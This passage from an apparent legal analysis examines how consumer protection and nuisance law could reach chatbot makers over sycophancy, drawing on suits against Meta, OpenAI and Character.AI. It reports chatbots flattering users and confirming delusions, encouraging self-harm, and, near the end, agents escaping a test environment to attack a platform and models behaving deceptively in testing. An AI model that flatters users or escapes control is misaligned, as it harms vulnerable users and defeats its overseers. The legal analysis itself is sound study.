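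Under its statement, the FTC also weighs the drawbacks of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate. One drawback could be a colder chatbot, but Pulipaka and colleagues avoided that with a prompt that asked for both warmth and accuracy. If companies can do the same in ordinary use, comfort is a poor reason to keep the false agreement.

Companies may already have better evidence. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former officials of the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, lists questions for chatbot makers, including whether they have compared sycophantic and less sycophantic versions on live users to see which kept more users or sold more subscriptions. If users stayed just as long with the less sycophantic version, the company could hardly claim that its customers needed sycophancy. If the company found that flattery sold subscriptions, it could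 say that customers valued it, but a state would use the same finding to show why the company kept it.

### How close are the cases on harmful interfaces?

Many of the FTC's unfairness cases about software design involve unwanted charges. In *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents, without their consent, for purchases their children made in apps. Amazon argued that parents could have used its parental controls or asked for refunds. The judge rejected this argument because people could not be expected to anticipate charges in apps labeled "free," and seeking a refund took time. The judge decided the case on the evidence before trial, so the ruling carries more weight than a settlement.

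Later cases concerned dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they didn't mean to make. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds after the FTC alleged that confusing buttons in *Fortnite* led players to buy items with a single press, sometimes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. In 2025 Amazon settled a case over enrolling people in its Prime subscription. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, put the settlement at $2.5 billion in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), but he treated it as enforcement of a statute on online subscriptions rather than of the general unfairness test.

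Sycophancy resembles these designs in some respects. A company can test versions on its users and keep whichever earns more, while the users do not notice what is influencing them. Some fixes are cheap. But an unwanted charge is itself a loss, and the company could have asked for consent before making it. With excessive validation, the harm comes later and through the user's own decisions. The interface cases therefore help a state more in showing that users could not reasonably avoid the injury than in showing the injury itself.

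Unfair-practice rules fit excessive validation more closely when it leads to a sale. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) uses consumer protection law to criticize advertising inside conversations that imitate intimacy or care. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that nobody else understands him, then asks him to upgrade to keep talking. If he pays, he loses money because the company exploited his attachment.

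The FTC's views on AI have changed with its leadership. *The Luring Test*, an earlier FTC staff post, warned AI companies that a product's design can be unfair. In December 2025 the Commission set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. According to Mufarrige, the Commission had brought the unfairness count without showing that injury was likely and had ignored the "obvious countervailing benefits" of AI. A chatbot company would cite that decision. But the feared injury in Rytr depended on customers posting false reviews for other people to read, whereas a sycophantic chatbot affects its own user directly.

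### The test applied to two conversations

A man writes a restaurant business plan that leaves out the rent. A chatbot calls the plan ready for investors, so he signs a lease, and he loses $60,000 when the restaurant closes. The loss is a substantial injury if the praise caused it. But he could have avoided it, because he had time to show the plan to an accountant, knew that premises cost money, and could have asked the chatbot to look for weaknesses. Encouragement also has some value, since an overly harsh chatbot might put people off sound ventures. A state would probably lose an unfairness claim. It would do better with a deception claim if the company had advertised the chatbot as a reliable judge of business plans.

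Suppose the man who sees messages in his neighbor's porch light talks to the chatbot every night for six weeks. It tells him the pattern is too regular to be chance and helps him keep a log of the flashes. In the fourth week his sister urges him to see a doctor, and the chatbot agrees that she may be working with the neighbor. He stops sleeping, loses his job and ends up in a psychiatric ward.

His illness and lost wages are tangible injuries, though the state would need expert evidence that the chatbot's replies made the illness worse or delayed treatment. He was physically able to avoid the harm by closing the app, but he would have needed to doubt the belief that the chatbot kept confirming, and his illness made that hard. The chatbot had also turned him against the person most likely to help. He may have found the conversations comforting, but the chatbot could have been kind to him without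 endorsing the delusion.

The company could point out that some people who say they are being watched are right. A chatbot that treated every such report as a symptom would fail a woman whose former husband has hidden a tracker in her car. But a chatbot can respond well both to her and to someone who is mistaken by suggesting ways to check the facts, without confirming either story. The state would have a good chance with this example if it could also show that the company's design regularly produces such conversations, because a single transcript would not establish a practice.

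### No fixed standard for "excessive"

Companies can object that nobody has defined how much validation is too much. Even the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues disagreed about what counts as sycophancy. A company facing penalties for every warm reply might make its chatbot cold. In July, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy under which undisclosed steering of a chatbot's answers could be deceptive, and Techdirt raises a related objection to it. In 2004 the agency declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced," because it would have had to evaluate the news itself. The July proposal relies on deception, but a regulator who called validation unfair would also have to judge the content of answers.

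Congress left unfairness undefined on purpose, expecting that any list of unfair practices would soon be out of date and full of loopholes. In its 1980 statement, the FTC quoted a 1931 opinion in which the Supreme Court said that the meaning must emerge through a "gradual process of judicial inclusion and exclusion." Courts still accept this approach. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel company argued that no rule had told it which security measures to take before hackers stole its guests' data. A federal appeals court let the case proceed, holding that the statute's cost-benefit test gave the company fair notice. A state could likewise show that a particular design failed this test without saying exactly where validation becomes excessive.

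The vagueness causes more trouble when a court has to write an order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to keep a "reasonable" data security program, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to stop "excessive validation" would probably fail for the same reason. The order would need to list specific steps, such as testing each model for sycophancy before release or dropping a reward signal based on users' approval until the model passes that test.

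### How state tests differ

States can define unfairness more broadly than Congress did, and many have. Several still use the "cigarette rule," which the FTC set out in 1964 while regulating cigarette advertising. Courts applying it consider whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it causes substantial injury. The FTC announced in 1980 that it would no longer rely on the morality factor, which it called largely duplicative, but courts in Connecticut and Illinois kept all three. In both states, a practice can be unfair if it meets one factor strongly or all three to a lesser degree.

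The rule gives more weight to how the company behaved. A state could call it unscrupulous to release a chatbot after expert testers had said that something seemed off, as OpenAI did in April 2025. OpenAI would reply that it began to withdraw the update within days. Courts can also consider whether consumers could have avoided the harm when deciding whether a practice is oppressive. In *Robinson v. Toyota Motor Credit* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a claim over car-lease charges partly because customers could have leased elsewhere, which meant the charges were not oppressive. Chatbot users can go elsewhere too, although that matters less for a user who is too ill to see a reason to leave.

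North Carolina uses similar language, and Sawchak and Nelson (2012) criticized its test as a list of adjectives that produced unpredictable results. They proposed also requiring that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. The restaurant owner's case would probably fail under that requirement, as it would under federal law. Without the requirement, the result would depend more on how a judge viewed the company's conduct. Massachusetts courts also apply a broad test, and the state has alleged in *Commonwealth v. Meta* that Instagram features designed to keep teenagers scrolling are unfair.

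California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but the state's appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. Others require a link to a policy stated in a constitution, statute or regulation, and still others apply the federal test. The California Supreme Court acknowledged the disagreement in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) but did not settle it. The man with the porch light would have a reasonable case if a court weighed harm against usefulness. If the court required a stated policy, his lawyers would need to find one, perhaps in the state's 2025 law on companion chatbots. A comparable policy requiring candor about restaurant plans would be harder to find.

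Other states ban unconscionable practices, which often means exploiting a customer's weakness. The attorneys general who warned AI companies about sycophantic outputs in December 2025 cited such bans, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025). Ohio courts consider whether the seller knowingly took advantage of a consumer who could not protect his interests because of a physical or mental infirmity, and whether the seller knowingly made a misleading statement of opinion on which the consumer was likely to rely. Telling a delusional man that the flashes look deliberate comes close to both.

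The difficulty is the word "knowingly." The company's computers held the man's messages, but perhaps no employee read them, so a court would have to decide whether the company knew what its software had processed. Ohio's statute also excludes claims for personal injury or death, so he could not use it to recover for his illness.

Texas allows consumers to sue over conduct that takes advantage of their lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree." But the statute protects people who seek or acquire goods or services by purchase or lease, so someone who used only a free chatbot might not qualify. In New York, 2025 amendments let the attorney general sue over abusive practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a person's reasonable reliance on a company to act in that person's interests. That wording could fit a chatbot that presents itself as a confidant,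 though a company would dispute that relying on a chatbot this way was reasonable.

### The Commission's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and inform users and parents. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

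*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) called chatbots "products like any other" and urged the FTC to act if later investigations showed violations. The FTC's study focuses on children and teenagers, although adults have reported delusions too. In February 2026, the leaders of the Senate's aging committee, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), wrote to the FTC about chatbots' risks to older adults and people with disabilities.

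The inquiry has not yet produced a public report. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that such studies usually take about five years but that he expected to publish this one in 2027. He said he did not "want to learn about the market through enforcement." He also expected the companies' answers to show what consumers expect from chatbots, which would help the agency judge whether the companies' claims are false. Evidence of consumer expectations would be more useful in a deception case than in an unfairness case.

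The FTC moved closer to litigation in October 2026 when it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that they followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. The agency also demanded marketing materials and documents about safeguards, which could be relevant to sycophancy, but neither report describes an investigation into flattering or validating replies.

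States can act without the FTC. In a late 2025 guide, the privacy advocacy group EPIC and three former federal officials argued that states can already use their bans on unfair and deceptive practices against chatbot makers. States also have a stronger financial remedy, since the FTC generally cannot collect civil penalties for a company's first unfair practice. According to Curi, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the same day the FTC sent its subpoenas.

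## What have states won from technology companies before?

The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 used a method that states had developed against cigarette makers. Mississippi sued the tobacco industry in 1994, and more than 40 states followed. Their lawyers obtained millions of pages of internal documents about addiction and marketing to teenagers. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years and agreed to stop using cartoons and billboards to sell cigarettes. States later investigated opioid sellers together, filed parallel suits and, in 2022, completed settlements worth up to $26 billion with three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson. The distributors also had to build a shared system for detecting suspicious orders. Also in 2022, the e-cigarette maker Juul agreed to pay 34 states and territories almost $440 million and to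 stop marketing to young people.

### Privacy settlements and a claim about AI accuracy

States' first cases against technology companies were mostly about privacy. In 2022 Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million over allegations that it had kept tracking people's locations after they thought they had turned tracking off. It also agreed to explain its tracking more clearly. Texas, acting alone, alleged that Meta had used people's biometric data without permission. Meta settled for $1.4 billion, which the state's attorney general called the largest settlement any single state had obtained (Lathan, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta must cough up a record $1.4 billion*). In 2025 Google settled privacy claims by Texas for nearly as much.

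These cases were mostly about whether a company had taken data without proper consent. The states did not have to show that a product had changed what anyone believed or did, and showing this is the hard part of a case about sycophancy.

Texas also brought an early AI case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software to summarize patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate and could mislead hospitals. In September 2024 the company settled without paying a penalty or admitting fault. It agreed to explain how it calculated any accuracy figure it advertised and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. No court ruled on the state's theory, but a chatbot maker that advertised a very low rate of sycophancy would risk the same kind of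 suit.

### The child safety suits against Meta

In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers, and a bipartisan group of attorneys general opened a joint investigation. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Most joined one federal complaint, and the others sued in their own state courts. They alleged that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use by children, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without the parental consent that federal law requires.

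New Mexico sued Meta separately in December 2023. Investigators for its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had posed as children on social media and documented the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response, according to Fortune (2026). The state sued under its consumer protection statute, the Unfair Practices Act, and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the public. In the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state's lawyers explain that they based the case on Meta's own designs and statements, not on users' posts, to avoid Section 230.

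New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), written by Judge Bryan Biedscheid, takes much of its evidence from Meta's internal documents. A 2018 report described autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like." In 2019, Meta's staff found that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to groomers, adults who befriend children to abuse them. A 2020 presentation stated that "approval and acceptance are huge rewards for teens," and a 2022 presentation put the share of teenage Instagram users with signs of problematic use at 18.3 percent. Meta published regular reports on how often posts broke its rules, but Biedscheid found them too hard to locate and too limited to correct what the company had told the public.

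On March 24, 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience (WTOP, 2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury in a private suit, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and YouTube negligent.

### How 37,500 teenagers became $375 million

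New Mexico's statute allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. Judge Biedscheid told the jurors to count only people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had.

The state asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 monthly teenage users, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). That figure matches the maximum penalty for every one of those users on both counts:

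207,800 users × 2 counts × $5,000 = $2.078 billion

The jury kept the $5,000 but reduced the number of users to 37,500:

37,500 users × 2 counts × $5,000 = $375 million

One juror told reporters that the number of teenagers, 37,500, was a compromise. If the jury had accepted half of the state's figure, the penalty would have been over $1 billion on the same evidence about Meta's conduct. The jurors did not have to find that any of those teenagers had become ill or met a predator.

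### The public nuisance order

Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself after a second trial in May. On August 6 he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening young people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the fund to paying for an environmental cleanup, in contrast to the jury's penalty, which punished past misconduct. The judge relied on earlier cases about lead paint in California and opioids in West Virginia. The state had asked for $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta after jury found tech giant*). Biedscheid awarded less because he limited the plan to five years instead of 15 and because other social media companies shared responsibility.

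For this claim, the state had to prove harm. Its expert Zachary Ward used a survey of New Mexico students and published research to estimate that 21 percent of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts testified that the research did not firmly establish causation, but the judge found their approach too narrow. He also rejected the argument that New Mexico's teenagers already faced unusual hardship, comparing them to the victim in the thin-skull rule, which holds a defendant liable for the full injury even if the victim was unusually vulnerable.

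Ward estimated that about four in five of the affected children would have had a mental health concern anyway. The figure could support a claim about the burden on schools and hospitals across the state, but it could not prove what caused any one child's condition.

Biedscheid was cautious about changing the platforms. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions but not to stop making the product. He accepted the comparison, treating Meta's platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the harm to children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to hide the number of "likes" from minors by default, to stop most notifications to them at night and during school, and to limit their use to 90 hours a month. Meta must also inform users about the risks.

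He did not restrict endless scrolling, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms, although he found that they contributed to compulsive use. Those features determine how people see posts, so changing them could violate the First Amendment or Section 230. He also worried that restricting only Meta would send users to its competitors.

The penalty and the fund total $942 million. Meta said after each decision that it would appeal. The August order protects only children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing the new safeguards, according to PBS. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

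### The settlement of August 2026

The other states' case took longer to reach a jury. In June 2026, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the states' claims in Meta's favor before trial, because the evidence left real disputes about deception and harmful design. The trial began in Oakland on August 18 with claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Eight days later, Meta announced a settlement with nearly every state.

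Meta's main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion. Only New Mexico and Florida stayed out, according to *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement with States* by Ortutay, Chan and Huamani. Florida's attorney general considered the terms too weak. Massachusetts joined, although its highest court had ruled in April that the state's own case, *Commonwealth v. Meta*, could proceed.

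The widely reported total of $18 billion is a maximum. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta definitely owes $12.19 billion over ten years under the main agreement. Meta will owe the full $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments.

Some of the restrictions will also tighten if competitors accept similar ones. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which would fall to one hour, and an overnight block from midnight to 6 a.m., which would expand to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Only a parent can lift either one. Making the strictest limits depend on rivals accepting similar ones partly answers Biedscheid's worry about singling out one company. *Eight states sue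 OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that Meta soon urged its competitors to adopt comparable measures.

Other terms apply regardless of what competitors do. Meta must stop showing minors the number of likes, remove image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer minors a feed that does not use their personal data to choose posts. It must answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor with access to company records and staff will report to a committee of attorneys general.

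Meta admitted no wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that most of the obligations last ten years and that individuals and school districts can continue their own suits. But private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce the agreement, and it does not set a legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. The federal settlement still needed Rogers's approval when the states announced it.

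The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls the settlement the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco deals. The opioid settlements were larger, so this is true only if they belong in another category. New Mexico's $942 million judgment comes to about $450 per resident, compared with roughly $40 to $55 per Californian under the settlement. But the settlement money does not depend on winning an appeal, and New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez called the settlement historic, according to Fortune (2026).

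### A $25 billion penalty under the same statute

In October 2026 New Mexico won a far larger judgment against Meta in an older case. The state had sued in 2021, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. A jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders, on subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation, had misled the public. This time the jury multiplied the number of misleading statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them to get almost 43.9 million violations, or about 1.7 million people per statement in a state of 2.1 million.

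At $5,000 per violation, the maximum came to about $219.5 billion. *"No corporation is too powerful"* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew considered that sum justified under the statute but reduced it to $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. Interest adds 15 percent a year, or about $10 million a day, during an appeal, which Torrez expects to take three or four years. Earlier in 2026, Meta had resolved cases brought by 46 other states and two territories for $459 million, an average of less than $10 million each.

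Legal experts interviewed in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) expected Meta's best argument on appeal to be about how violations were counted. The state did not have to show that any particular person had seen a statement or relied on it. The law professor Eric Goldman asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" Meta also argues that the penalty violates constitutional limits on excessive fines. Another professor, Daryl Lim, said a court will not necessarily overturn the penalty for its size alone, because the legislature chose to allow a penalty for each violation.

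For a chatbot maker, the choice between these counting methods could matter more than the evidence of harm. Suppose a company falsely stated on three occasions that its chatbot tells users when they are wrong, and a million people in the state use it. If 20,000 of them would not have used it had they known the truth, the jury instruction in the child safety case would allow at most $100 million. If every user counts once for every statement, the maximum is $15 billion. A state could propose counting every sycophantic reply instead, but neither New Mexico jury counted violations that finely.

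### What carries over to chatbots

The states won these judgments based on what companies had told the public, how they had used data, and features such as notifications and endless scrolling. None of the judgments was based on the wording of a machine's answers.

Legal claims that a company misrepresented its product's safety are the easiest to apply to chatbots, and the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely on them heavily. The evidence is also likely to be similar. In the New Mexico trials, the state could compare Meta's public assurances with the company's own research, and discovery could let a state do the same with OpenAI's tests for sycophancy. A state seeking civil penalties for deception would also avoid much of the dispute over whether chatbots cause psychosis, since New Mexico's jury could count misinformed users without deciding which of them had been hurt. A nuisance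 claim would be harder because nobody has produced an estimate like Ward's for chatbots.

The jury's finding of unconscionable practices may also be useful, because a chatbot that tells a lonely 14-year-old that nobody else understands her could be taking advantage of the same inexperience. But that finding concerned children, and the states have no comparable verdict for adults.

The nuisance order gives states less help with the design of a chatbot. Meta's recommendation algorithm, which selects posts that a user is likely to engage with, is the closest thing in its apps to a chatbot's reward signal. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, testified as an expert that Meta could use other goals, such as users' well-being or what they value over the long run. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court still refused to order any change to the algorithms. Judge Biedscheid found the state's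 proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable," and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. In the factory comparison, a chatbot's flattering reply is the product itself. An order to make a chatbot less validating would face the same vagueness objection, and probably a stronger First Amendment objection.

Judge Biedscheid did restrict one kind of chatbot conversation. Meta must prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized exchanges with its AI chatbots, and must prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such exchanges with a minor. Meta had expressed surprise that people used the chatbots in unintended ways, but Biedscheid thought the company should have expected it, especially from teenagers. He did not explain how these limits fit with his caution about the First Amendment. The limits are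 much easier to define than a limit on validation, because a company can recognize a romantic conversation with a minor more reliably than it can judge how much encouragement a user's plan deserves.

States may get more from a settlement than from a court ruling. Meta agreed to offer minors a feed without personalized recommendations less than three weeks after Judge Biedscheid had declined to interfere with its algorithms. A chatbot maker could agree to test each model for sycophancy and let an auditor check the results, even if a court would hesitate to order those steps.

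Some of Meta's terms could apply to chatbots almost unchanged. A daily limit and an overnight block might have shortened the conversations of Aquilina's 13-year-old patient, but they would not have stopped the chatbot from suggesting she had supernatural powers.

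## What do states allege against chatbot makers, and is deception easier to prove?

On December 9, 2025, ten months before eight states sued OpenAI, state attorneys general (2025) from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies. They warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might violate state law. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes an earlier letter about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children.

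### The letter of December 2025

The attorneys general wrote that a sycophantic model "single-mindedly pursues human approval," for instance by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers. Their list of effects comes almost word for word from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI would have trouble calling the definition unfair. They defined a "delusional" output much more broadly, as one that is false or likely to mislead, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. That would cover ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong train time.

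They wrote that state law requires companies to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and protect children's privacy online. They added that a company may face criminal liability when its chatbot encourages a crime or a suicide. They did not explain which of these laws an agreeable answer would break. Much of the letter concerns more serious conduct, such as a chatbot telling a child to stop taking psychiatric medication and how to hide this from his parents. A court could find that conduct unlawful without ruling on flattery.

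The attorneys general blamed sycophancy on training models for human approval, especially with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but conceded that this training can make a model sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer." Companies can use that concession because good intentions can reduce a penalty, though they are no defense to most consumer protection claims.

The letter ended with 16 demands, and the companies had until January 16, 2026, to commit to them. The companies were to test models for sycophancy before release, recall any they could not fix, allow outside audits, publish a log of incidents, notify users who had received harmful sycophantic replies, and keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue. Notifying users would be difficult because even experts disagree about which replies are sycophantic. Another demand, for a warning that stays on the screen,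 closely resembles the banner that had little effect in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues.

The attorneys general asked for replies by email to staff lawyers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, so the companies did not have to answer in public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such letters have no legal force but create a record that the companies received a warning. That record could affect the penalty a court sets. In Florida, for example, a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

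Twelve states did not sign: Arizona, California, Georgia, Indiana, Kansas, Maine, Nebraska, North Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas and Wisconsin. Arizona, California, Kansas and Nebraska sued OpenAI within a year anyway.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

The first suits concerned children. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk with invented personalities. Kentucky alleged that the company had presented the service as harmless entertainment while its chatbots encouraged self-harm and drew children into emotional dependence. The state sued under its consumer protection and data privacy statutes, seeking money and changes to the company's practices.

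Kentucky's design allegations are mainly that the characters seem human and caring, which overlaps with excessive validation but is not the same. A character can make a child dependent by pleading with her not to leave, even if it never agrees with anything she says. Character Technologies stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, which gives a court less reason to order new protections for children but does not rule out penalties for earlier conduct.

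### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida addressed sycophancy in much more depth. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 in a state court in Highlands County, names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Four of its ten counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

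Florida alleges that OpenAI makes money "through ChatGPT affirming whatever users tell it." The state says OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT unlikely to say no, because longer conversations bring in more training data and subscriptions. Florida had signed the December letter, which described such behavior as unintended, so OpenAI will probably quote the letter in its defense.

Florida's most detailed example is Allan Brooks, who came to believe during weeks of conversation that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break modern encryption. When he asked whether ChatGPT was role-playing, it said no and told him he was "deep in the woods of something real." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found in the logs that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their communications and flattered him in 91 percent. ChatGPT also told Brooks he needed a paid subscription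 to develop the theory, and he bought one immediately. Brooks lives in Canada, so Florida can use his case to show how the product behaves but can hardly collect a penalty for what happened to him.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That ratio proves little, because yes is the right answer to much of what people ask a chatbot.

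Florida also applies OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had given "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to the version Adam Raine used, which predates the update OpenAI was describing. Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought *Raine v. OpenAI*, died on April 11, 2025, and the update did not begin to reach users until April 24. Florida will need other evidence that earlier versions of GPT-4o were sycophantic too.

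None of the ten counts mentions sycophancy. The practices listed as unlawful include missing age checks, inadequate testing, features that promote compulsive use, and a chatbot that pretends to have human emotions. A judge could uphold every count without ruling on whether excessive validation is unlawful.

Florida needs the tort counts to seek compensation for the suicides and killings that fill much of the complaint, because its consumer protection statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. OpenAI can respond that those claims belong to the families, not the attorney general. The count for unconscionable practices looks weak because Florida relies on a contract-law definition that requires unreasonably one-sided terms but identifies no such term. Instead, it repeats its charge that OpenAI misled people about safety.

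Florida wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and court orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. It also wants OpenAI to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. It does not specifically ask for a less agreeable chatbot, so a judge could order one only under the state's general request that OpenAI stop any practices that violate the law.

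### Eight suits in one day

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

The states sued in state court, which makes the cases hard to combine. Federal courts can hear disputes over state law when the parties are citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen for that purpose, so OpenAI would need another reason to move the cases to federal court. Florida tried to rule out one such reason by declaring that it was making no federal claims. OpenAI may therefore have to defend nine suits under nine different statutes, and winning in Iowa would not end the case in Kansas.

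*OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists the laws behind four of the suits. Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act, Kansas on its Consumer Protection Act, and West Virginia on its consumer protection laws. Nebraska uses two consumer statutes and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which concerns online services that children use. The four attorneys general said ChatGPT can weaken critical thinking and encourage paranoia, delusions and unhealthy relationships.

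Iowa comes closest to alleging excessive validation. As Levy reported, the state alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Its attorney general, Brenna Bird, called the chatbot a "fake friend," which suggests that she considers its friendly manner deceptive. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to reveal personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents. Nebraska focuses more on what OpenAI told the public, alleging that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT was safe, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

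OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards against material on self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or building skills, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. Even with an average that low, a small number of teenagers could be talking to it for hours every night, and the suits are about users like those.

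West Virginia Attorney General JB McCuskey said ChatGPT has "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide. If OpenAI's list of safeguards is accurate, McCuskey overstated the case, and the dispute would be about how well the safeguards work. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri also said the company wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company." That may be fair as policy, but showing that competitors make the same statements is not usually a defense to a deception claim.

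### California's suit is about something else

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over hacking rather than sycophancy. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In August, state attorneys general (2026) had told the company to preserve its records of the attack and warned that it might have violated consumer protection laws.

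California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the claim that won New Mexico a $567 million fund from Meta. A nuisance claim lets the state ask a court to order OpenAI to remove a continuing danger. The claim suits escaped agents better than flattery, because the victims of escaped agents include people and companies that never chose to use an OpenAI product. Users harmed by excessive validation chose the product, and a state would have to show that their many injuries together harm the public.

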